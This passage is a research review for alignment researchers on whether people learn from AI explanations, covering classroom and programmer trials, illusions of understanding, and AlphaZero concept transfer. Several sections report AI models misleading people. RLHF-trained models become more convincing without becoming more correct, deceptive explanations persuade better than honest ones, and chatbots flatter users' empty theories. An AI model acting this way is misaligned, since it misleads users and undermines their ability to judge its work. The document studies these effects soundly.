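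A better test of understanding comes from an experiment in seven English schools. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, gave 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Each pupil studied one passage with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 turbo and took notes on the other, either with or without the chatbot. They had ten to fifteen minutes for each passage and didn't know a test was coming.

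Three days later, the pupils answered questions about both passages. Some questions only required remembering a fact. Others, which the researchers counted as comprehension, required connecting information from different places in the passage and inferring things it only implied. On the comprehension questions, pupils averaged 4.89 points out of 12 after taking notes and 4.00 after using the chatbot alone, an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.38. The effect size for remembering facts was 0.44. Pupils who used the chatbot and took notes did slightly better than they did with the chatbot alone, by 0.14 on comprehension and 0.13 on facts, but recalled no more when asked to write down everything they remembered. These results come from the 344 pupils who remained after exclusions.

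The experiment shows only that the chatbot helped less than taking notes did. Nobody in it simply read a passage, so the chatbot could have helped a little, made no difference or done harm. The researchers add in Schools Week that the test covered only what was in the passages. A pupil who had asked the chatbot why the United States feared communism might have learned a lot from the answer and got no credit for it.

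All the pupils had received advice on active reading before they started, including suggestions for using the chatbot to connect ideas, but they still did worse with the chatbot than with a blank notepad. Intending to engage actively with an AI's analysis may therefore not be enough.

### Pupils who could ask for the answer

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when people ask an AI too soon. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic such as combinatorics, and the pupils practised on problems, then took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems.

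The classes differed only in what students could use during the practice period. Some had their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, the same model with more detailed instructions.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% compared with classes that had only textbooks. On the exam, the same pupils scored 17% lower than the textbook group. That percentage makes the harm sound larger than it was, because scores were low overall. The textbook group averaged 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT Base lowered this by 0.054, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, practicing with a tool that visibly improved their work left the pupils less able to do the work themselves.

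One possible reason is that the pupils learned faulty methods from GPT-4, which often got the mathematics wrong. When the researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each problem, it answered correctly only 51% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether GPT Base's faulty reasoning had misled the pupils. If it had, pupils should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the practice problems where GPT Base usually reasoned badly. The model's logical errors sharply lowered pupils' scores on the practice problems. But they made no statistically significant difference to the harm on the matching exam problems, and the evidence that arithmetic errors did was weak. The researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch, and a pupil who copies an answer skips the problem whether or not the answer is correct.

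If that's right, an AI analysis of agency could be entirely correct and still leave its reader unable to say anything about agency without it.

### Tutors that hold back

GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Pupils who used it scored 127% higher in practice than those with textbooks. On the exam they scored 0.004 lower, which is indistinguishable from no difference. So the harm more or less disappeared, but the pupils hadn't learned any more than they would have from a textbook.

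The two tools differed in more than the hints, because teachers had also put the correct solution to each problem into GPT Tutor's instructions, along with pupils' common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of giving correct answers, although the comparison between problems suggests that the hints mattered more.

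A Harvard trial had a much more positive result. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in an introductory physics course. The 194 students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, one topic in class and the other with the tutor, and took tests before and after. They learned significantly more with the tutor, in less time. In *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, Liang summarises the preprint's main result as students learning more than twice as much with the tutor.

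The class was a demanding comparison. Students worked on problems together, got feedback, and received explanations only after some trial and error. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught". KQED reports that the AI tutor took students through the same activities and encouraged them to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer. Kestin had also given it the feedback notes he planned to use in class.

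Students had to do the work in both settings, so the tutor's advantage probably came from something a class can't offer, such as going at each student's pace and answering each student's questions. That fits Malfatti's view that a good explainer adjusts to what the listener already thinks. But the researchers limit their claim to a first substantial introduction to difficult material, and suggest using the class time the tutor frees up for advanced problem-solving.

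### Fifty-two programmers

The most informative experiment on adults at work is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, one of which had to print a message every second while other functions ran. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write both programs in full if asked.

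The programmers then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who hadn't (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant's users had finished the coding task only slightly sooner on average, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

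Preventing people from using AI in such a test takes some effort. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

Experience didn't seem to protect programmers from doing worse with AI. The group without AI did better on average among those with one to three years of experience, four to six years, and seven or more, although only four people were in the one-to-three-year range. This matters for alignment researchers because they also know a good deal about their field when they meet an unfamiliar idea in it.

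The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it's only suggestive, but their explanation is plausible. Certain functions in Trio do nothing unless you put "await" in front of them. Someone who forgets it gets a warning and has to work out why the function never ran, which teaches them what "await" is for. The quiz asked about this. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI.

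The programmers with the assistant used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted them into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the programmers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
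| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or repair the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people in the first row started the same way as those who delegated, by having the AI write the program. But they then asked it questions until they understood what it had written, and they scored more than twice as high. The iterative debuggers sent up to 15 queries and took the longest of anyone, but they asked the AI to solve problems rather than explain them, and they got the lowest scores. So a long conversation with an AI isn't in itself a sign that somebody is learning. Extra effort doesn't always help either. Some people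 typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer but didn't noticeably change their scores.

The study randomly assigned who got the assistant, but each programmer who had it chose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a survey of this research from May 2026, accordingly lists the study as a randomised trial in which usage was only observed. A programmer who finds concurrency easy may ask good conceptual questions and also do well on the quiz, while one who is lost may keep pasting in error messages because she doesn't know what else to try. If so, telling her to ask conceptual questions might not help her much. The groups are also tiny, and the most impressive score in the table comes from a group of two people.

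### Doing the part that the test asks for

The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is better evidence that how people use an AI matters, because classes were assigned to the tools at random. Together with the programmers' recordings and the note-takers' scores, it supports the view that people learn what they work out for themselves, whether or not an AI is involved. Yorgey makes roughly the same point about monads.

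The evidence is less clear on whether readers have to attempt an answer before seeing the AI's. Both tutors that did no harm encouraged this, but neither trial tested its effect separately from everything else. The two best-scoring programmers got the complete solution first and then analyzed it. Trying first may just be the most reliable way to ensure that readers do the work, since someone who already has the answer can easily stop there.

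Conceptual questions seem to help people learn, but asking for an explanation is not enough. Of the 25 programmers with AI whose recordings Shen and Tamkin could analyse, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and requests for explanation were the most common kind of query. Yet the AI group as a whole learned less than the group without AI. The AI users who asked only conceptual questions had to write the program themselves, so they found out at once whether they had understood the answer. Someone who reads an explanation of what an optimiser is and then moves on doesn't get that test.

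### Averages and newer models

Someone who read only reviews of this research would probably be more optimistic. *The calculator analogy* reports that four meta-analyses from 2025 (studies that pool the results of many others) tend to associate language models with moderate to large improvements in achievement. But Kreijkes and colleagues note that several studies in this literature let students use a language model during the assessment, so some of the improvement may reflect the model's work rather than the students' learning. GPT Base, for example, would look excellent if judged only by practice scores.

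An average across trials also hides how much they differ, so it is a poor guide to what a particular person will get from a particular way of using an AI. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, finds an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations from personalised learning aids based on language models, across 12 studies with 955 participants. But it estimates that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.81 and 1.88, which ranges from serious harm to an enormous benefit. It rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

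The models in these experiments are now old. The English pupils used GPT-3.5 turbo, the Turkish pupils GPT-4, and the programmers GPT-4o, even though that paper came out in 2026. *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*, from gentic.news, is a second-hand account of another GPT-4o trial, in which the tutor personalised the problems students worked on.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but mistakes don't seem to have been the main problem in Turkey. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, and suggests that the tasks rarely needed anything the older model couldn't do. A task like finding a better definition of agency would need more, so a stronger model might well have more to teach there. But a stronger model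 can also do more of the work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with tools that write and run code on their own, because they require even less from the user. Nobody has shown which of these effects is larger.

### From settled knowledge to unsettled ideas

Everything people had to learn in these experiments was already known. Historians know what happened in the Cuban missile crisis, and the Trio library comes with documentation. Most of the learners were novices, and even the experienced programmers were new to Trio. Chess players and mathematicians who learn from AI systems are a different case. Deconfusion deals with ideas that nobody has settled yet, which changes what these results mean for it in several ways.

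The most encouraging results depended on people who already understood the subject. Teachers wrote out the solutions and common mistakes for GPT Tutor, and Kestin gave the physics tutor his own notes. Nobody can write such instructions for a tutor on agency. The tutor could still require the reader to try first before it shows its view, but if it then marks her answer wrong, there is no solution sheet to check that judgment against. The results for GPT Base may therefore be a better guide to questions of this kind than the results for the tutors.

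Another difference counts in the AI's favour. The experiments that found a loss compared the AI with other ways of learning the same thing, such as a textbook or a Google search. If an AI comes up with a new distinction that makes agency less confusing, there won't be a textbook on it. The reader would have to discover the distinction herself or go without it, so her situation is more like the comparison between ChatGPT's mathematics help and no help. The losses in the other experiments are still a reason to be careful about how she reads the analysis, but only a weak reason not to read it.

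The tests were also easier than a test of deconfusion would be. The Turkish exam problems closely resembled the practice problems, and the English pupils answered questions about passages they had studied. Neither test required anyone to notice that an idea had stopped working. The programmers' debugging questions came closest to testing this, and the group with AI fell furthest behind on those questions.

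If Shen and Tamkin are right that the programmers without AI learned from their errors, conceptual work has a further disadvantage. The programmers could learn this way because the computer reported their errors within seconds, but someone who writes a bad definition of "optimiser" gets no such warning.

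## Can readers tell whether they have understood?

A reader who misunderstands an analysis of "optimiser" gets no error message, so she has to rely mostly on her own sense of understanding. Nguyen worried that this sense doesn't reliably reflect usable understanding, and that people stop inquiring when it is strong.

AI-written text may make it even harder for readers to tell whether they have understood, because it is so easy to read. Difficulty is a useful warning, since a reader who has to read a paragraph three times knows she hasn't understood it yet. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers from an AI weaken this warning, so that people, especially those new to the subject, accept what they might otherwise have checked. It also describes people mistaking outside information for their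 own knowledge. Someone who follows every sentence of a model's paragraph on chess programs and rocks could easily make both mistakes, accepting the paragraph without checking it and taking the ease of the prose for her own grasp of optimisation.

Good explanations are also easy to read, and people who have understood something usually feel that they have. So a stronger feeling of understanding doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. An experiment can show a problem only if it measures the feeling separately from what people can do, or at least from whether the things they accept are true.

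### Feeling that you understand a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured only whether people felt they understood. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to display what a machine-learning model bases its predictions on. The models predicted things such as a patient's risk of a heart attack or the demand for rental bikes. Everyone saw each chart twice, once on its own and once with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some people saw the explanations first. Each time, they rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The explanations raised the average from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the model's prediction also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01, and almost all of that increase was associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

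Truss and colleagues did not ask participants any questions about the charts that had right or wrong answers. They acknowledge this and say their results are consistent with either a real gain in understanding or an illusion of one.

At least some participants seem likely to have had an illusion of understanding, because the largest rise, about half a point, came with a heatmap of a circuit board that a model had classified as defective. Participants read that yellow marks the areas that most influenced the model, and which part of the board an inspector should look at. This helps people read the picture but explains very little about how the model works, which is what they now more readily claimed to understand. This resembles the mistake about the Bluetooth speaker. But the statement is vague, and some participants may have taken it to mean "I can see what this chart is telling me", which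 may have been true.

Participants also spent only about 5% longer on the pages that had an explanation, which could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the explanations, or the explanations may have saved them time working out the charts. An earlier version of the experiment, with 63 people and explanations by the older GPT-4o, produced a slightly larger rise in perceived understanding (0.43 points), so there is no sign that this effect needs a very capable model.

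### Estimating your own score

Other experiments compared how well people thought they had done with how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT open on the same screen. These problems are closer to conceptual research than most test questions are, because they ask about arguments. In one, an author argues that a lie detector is worthless if people who know they are lying can fool it, and the participant has to pick out what this implies.

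Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. They got about 13 problems right on average, roughly three more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

In the earlier study, as in much research of this kind, the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most. That pattern disappeared among people using ChatGPT, whose errors in judging themselves no longer varied with how well they did. Fernandes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 452 people, including a group without AI, and paid extra for accurate self-assessment. The results were much the same. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more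 than one message per question. Someone who pastes in a problem and accepts the reply has little chance to learn how hard the problem was.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) provides evidence that AI does not generally inflate people's view of themselves. In the study, 704 people predicted how many of the six items on a final test they would get right. On average, every group did better than it had predicted, by 0.93 items among people without AI and by 0.53 among people who had AI and no other help. The AI users were therefore a little more confident relative to their scores, which made their average prediction more accurate. The gap between prediction and score did not differ reliably across the five groups. People with and without AI were also about equally good at being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

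The law school participants estimated a score they had achieved with ChatGPT, so much of their error may have been about ChatGPT. Participants in the other study predicted their own results on a final test. People may misjudge what an AI has done for them more than they misjudge what they know. That would explain both results, though neither study was designed to test it. If people do misjudge in this way, a researcher who has just read an AI's analysis of agency would do better to ask herself "what could I say about this tomorrow?" than "how good was that?"

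### Explanations that persuade without informing

Readers also have to decide whether an analysis is correct, and explanations affect that judgment in a way that has little to do with their content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In part of the study, they varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest answers gave no reasons, only a sentence like "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

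People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant had a 54% chance of being more confident in the right one when explanations were long, and a 57% chance when no reasons were given. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So these probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

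Some of this is easy to fix. People paid attention to phrases like "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were considerably better at judging whether the model's answers were right. But their own answers didn't improve, because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't tell you the right answer.

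Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions they went along with the model in 82% of cases, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model was (33% compared with 39%). An alignment researcher reading about a familiar debate is better placed than these participants were, but less so when the analysis introduces a concept that nobody has used before, since she has no independent knowledge of it either. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Newer models are right more often, so confidence in them is more often justified, but that alone wouldn't help a reader spot their errors.

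Text that looks like an explanation might be enough to raise readers' confidence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models as the readers. They included a placebo, a text that took the place of an explanation but lacked its useful content, and concluded that the presence of text raised confidence and that its content didn't matter. This isn't evidence about people, but the design would be a good one to try on them. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which human users found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

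Explanations can also make false claims more believable. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports an experiment in which an AI told people whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, with or without giving a reason. The deceptive explanations convinced people more than the honest ones did. Someone who asks for an analysis of optimisation isn't normally using a system set up to deceive them, but ordinary training might have a similar effect.

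Many chatbots get their style of answering from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they like. If the raters miss an error, the training rewards it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people could evaluate answers from a model before and after RLHF, and found that the training had made the model more convincing but not more correct. In earlier demonstrations, researchers had told models to deceive people or used rewards designed to be gamed, whereas this study used a standard procedure.

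That finding is about models and training methods from 2024. The more recent experiments on people don't compare a model before and after training, so we can't use them to determine whether current training still has this effect. They do show whether people still have trouble with the resulting explanations.

### Arguments for and against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several explanation formats on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They recruited 25 high school graduates for each format. Each participant judged eight answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Half of them were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

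One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterwards to argue that the answer was right. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
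| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against an answer really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The after-the-fact explanations, which were one-sided, slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers. But people who saw the traces accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw no explanation, and they accepted many more of the right ones. Overall, they were as accurate as people who saw arguments for and against.

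The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from about a hundred judgments, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. The results include no significance tests.

The advantage of the for-and-against format, if it is real, is in the kind of mistake people make. People who saw this format accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the traces. That may be preferable in conceptual research, because doubting a good definition for a month does less harm than accepting a bad one and perhaps building several papers on it.

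Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and this is the best evidence in the study about the sense of understanding. The one-sided explanations did best, with 83% of responses calling them helpful. Yet a different model had written them after R1 had already answered, so they weren't an account of how R1 got there. The traces did worst, at 56.5%. (Traces aren't necessarily an accurate record of a model's reasoning either, but they are at least what it wrote on the way to the answer.)

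When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. So finding a trace unhelpful was a fairly good sign that the answer was wrong. Readers of the one-sided explanations rarely found them unhelpful, and when they did, their judgments were no better than chance. This fits the idea that smooth prose removes a useful warning, although people weren't randomly assigned to find a trace helpful.

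A one-sided analysis of "optimiser" would give the definition, a chess program that fits it and a rock that doesn't. Its reader may never think to ask whether the definition has counterexamples. A for-and-against version would add the liver as a counterexample. The reader can then see that two things she believes conflict, which Malfatti thinks a confused person often needs to be shown.

The format can fail, however, if the arguments against are weak. A reader who sees three weak objections, each with a good reply, will probably end up more confident in the definition than if she had seen none, with little reason to be. Researchers can check whether the objections helped with an exam problem, because it has a known answer, but nobody can do that yet for a definition of agency. It's also unclear how much the format helps people who know the subject. Participants who said they already knew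 the answer to a problem judged best when they saw no explanation (80%) and worst when they saw arguments for and against (61.5%), but there can't have been many of these judgments.

People can accept a correct answer without understanding it. A participant could do well in this experiment by noticing that one side argued more convincingly, and still be unable to solve a similar problem the next day.

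### Three illusions in science

Most people in these experiments judged questions outside their expertise. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that scientists who use AI are also at risk, and they describe three illusions.

The first is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something, such as how a zipper works, better than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that suit AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe an AI tool has no point of view, or can represent all of them, when it reflects the points of view of its developers and training data.

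All three illusions could affect someone who asks a model to list and rank possible definitions of an optimiser. She may understand the top-ranked definition less well than she thinks. She may assume the list is complete, which is a looser version of the illusion of breadth. She may also treat the ranking as neutral, though the model probably learned about the subject from a small group of people who already agreed on which questions to ask.

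Messeri and Crockett base their argument on trust. Nobody can know everything, so scientists have to decide which colleagues to rely on for other parts of a subject. People increasingly extend this trust to AI. Experiments have found that they are more willing to do so when a task seems objective, needs careful thought, or is difficult, and when they have a lot of work. Scientific research often meets all of these conditions. Once a scientist treats a tool as a knowledgeable colleague, she may start to feel that she understands whatever it appears to understand.

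The findings about trust come from experiments, as does the evidence for the first illusion, though the classic studies of that illusion didn't involve AI. The rest of Messeri and Crockett's case is argument, and they don't report an experiment on whether scientists who use AI overestimate their understanding more than scientists who don't. The other two illusions would be harder to measure, since someone would have to compare the range of ideas a field explores with the range its scientists think it explores. Their warning that science may "produce more but understand less" is therefore a prediction. They say that some ways of using AI carry these risks, not that scientists should avoid it.

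They expect the risks to persist as the models improve, and perhaps to grow as the tools become more convincingly human. This prediction seems right about explanatory depth, because even a correct analysis can leave a reader feeling that she understands more than she does. The prediction is less convincing about breadth, because a better model might suggest definitions that no researcher had thought of, and a field that took them seriously would explore more than it did before.

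### Breakthroughs that weren't

The closest case to conceptual research in this literature is that of people who came to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made a theoretical breakthrough. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) addresses such people directly in a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts a lot of writing about alignment.

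In the typical case it describes, the person has had a long discussion with a model, or has its memory feature switched on. The model has helped develop the theory, perhaps by putting it into mathematical terms, and has said it is important. Sometimes the model has even said that the person's doubts are a sign that the theory is valid. The subject is often physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, and the theory tends to combine several fields and use words like "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". The person hasn't published in the area.

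In a reply to a comment, eggsyntax says the problem with these theories is often that they are fuzzy descriptions in terms too imprecise to make any definite claim about the world. That is very close to what Soares means by confusion, but the people involved feel that they understand. They can presumably restate their theories and apply them to new subjects without much trouble, as Nguyen's conspiracy theorists can, but they can't tell that the theories make no definite claim.

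The first of the post's two main checks is to show the theory to a model that hasn't seen the earlier conversation, without revealing whose theory it is, since models often offer validation when they think they are talking to the author. The post advises deciding how much weight to give the verdict before reading it, and not taking any criticism back to the first model, because a model that has fooled you once may well talk you out of the criticism too.

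The second check is to turn the theory into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, write down in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. Good conceptual research often fails this check. Filan's post about bottle caps, for example, made no measurable prediction.

One commenter made a similar objection about science in general, noting that scientists also do observational studies, explain existing results, and restate theories in simpler forms that predict nothing new. The commenter would instead ask whether people know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to others. The reply was that many of those who had been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them.

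This worry is justified. One person built a theory in the style of early cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals) with an AI's help, then read a warning of this kind. They half decided that it didn't apply, because the AI had seemed only to organise reasoning that was already there, and they kept working on the theory in constant dread. The experts they wrote to never answered. A conceptual researcher could give the same reason for skipping the second check, and might be right.

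We can't tell from these cases how often people are fooled, because they came to light only when something went wrong. Nobody writes a warning about someone who got a modest but sound idea from a long conversation, or who realised the same evening that a grand theory was empty. The post says that many more people have fooled themselves than have made real breakthroughs, which is plausible, but it gives no figures. Another commenter doubted that anyone skilled enough to do meaningful new research would be fooled. Experienced alignment researchers do have colleagues who criticise their work and a literature to compare it with, which most of the people in the post seem to have lacked.

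They were also defending their own theories, which they badly wanted to be true. Someone who asks a model to explain an existing debate has much less at stake. But researchers also use models to develop their own half-formed ideas, and that situation is much more like the one in the post.

The post adds that a model's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea, because whether an idea is right depends on its content. But a reader may be unable to judge the content. A fresh model can probably recognise a misuse of quantum mechanics, because there are textbooks to compare it with. If the reader asks it about a new definition of agency, she gets a second piece of fluent AI-written analysis and has to decide whether she has understood that one.

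## Have experts learned new concepts from AI systems?

Chess is a good place to find out whether people can learn a concept that only a machine had, because a player who thinks she has learned an idea from an AI can test her understanding without asking a second AI to judge it. She can choose a move in a position she has never seen and compare it with the choice of a program that plays far better than she does.

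In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the world's best chess players new concepts from AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could have developed ideas that aren't in any chess book.

### Finding something to teach

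AlphaZero couldn't describe its concepts in words, so Schut and colleagues had to extract them from its neural network. When the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers, which is higher when the concept is more present.

To find the weights, they used the program's own search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues compared this line of play with worse lines that it had explored, and looked for the simplest set of weights $v$ that separated them:

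$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^{+}_t \ge v \cdot z^{-}_t \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

$z^{+}_t$ stands for the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z^{-}_t$ for those at the same depth in a rejected line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. The researchers used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

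This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. The researchers then checked whether each candidate could be taught to another network. They used an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero as the student, one that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

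The researchers also wanted concepts that people didn't already have. They tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and separately from its activations on games between grandmasters. They dropped the concept if the reconstruction from the grandmasters' games was at least as accurate, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

### Teaching it to grandmasters

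Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four positions per concept at each stage. First they tried to find the best move. Then they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a position belonged to or described any of the concepts in words.

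| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the experts improved from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The last stage was an unaided test of new-case questions, so this improvement is better evidence of transfer than any result from the experiments on novices.

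One of the positions shows what the players could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero moved it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and carry on developing. White then stands better, but would be lost if the pawn weren't on h6. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised the players. On the concept this position illustrates, one grandmaster went from solving none of four positions to solving two.

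### How much the scores can support

The study had no control group, so we don't know how much the grandmasters would have improved without learning these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues say the middle stage may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They doubt this mattered much, because top players look for such moves all the time. But a player who has just seen a dozen of his natural moves turn out wrong has good reason to distrust the next one. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, as the comparison networks did, and then taken the same final test, but that wasn't practical with only four participants, each learning different concepts.

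The positions used before and after teaching were assigned at random, so they may also have differed in difficulty. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 positions. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but the usual calculation across 13 concepts would give at least 0.3 for changes like these. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems about right.

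It's also unclear how well the grandmasters could explain what they had learned. They called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", and one of them explained a plan in detail. But Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that it may not be obvious what two positions from the same concept have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to apply an idea to new cases without being able to state it. That is enough to win at chess, but it would be only part of deconfusion, because a researcher who can recognise agents but can't explain how can't do much to help her colleagues recognise them.

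The way the experts learned is closer to what Yorgey recommends than to reading an analysis. They worked on each position before they saw the answer, and they learned from examples without any explanation. The study therefore supports the claim that experts can acquire a machine's concepts, but it did not test whether they can do so by reading prose.

### Go players after AlphaGo

A much larger body of evidence comes from Go, where players learned from AI outside an experiment. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 players could train with superhuman programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, considering only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the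 researchers used a strong program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's best move.

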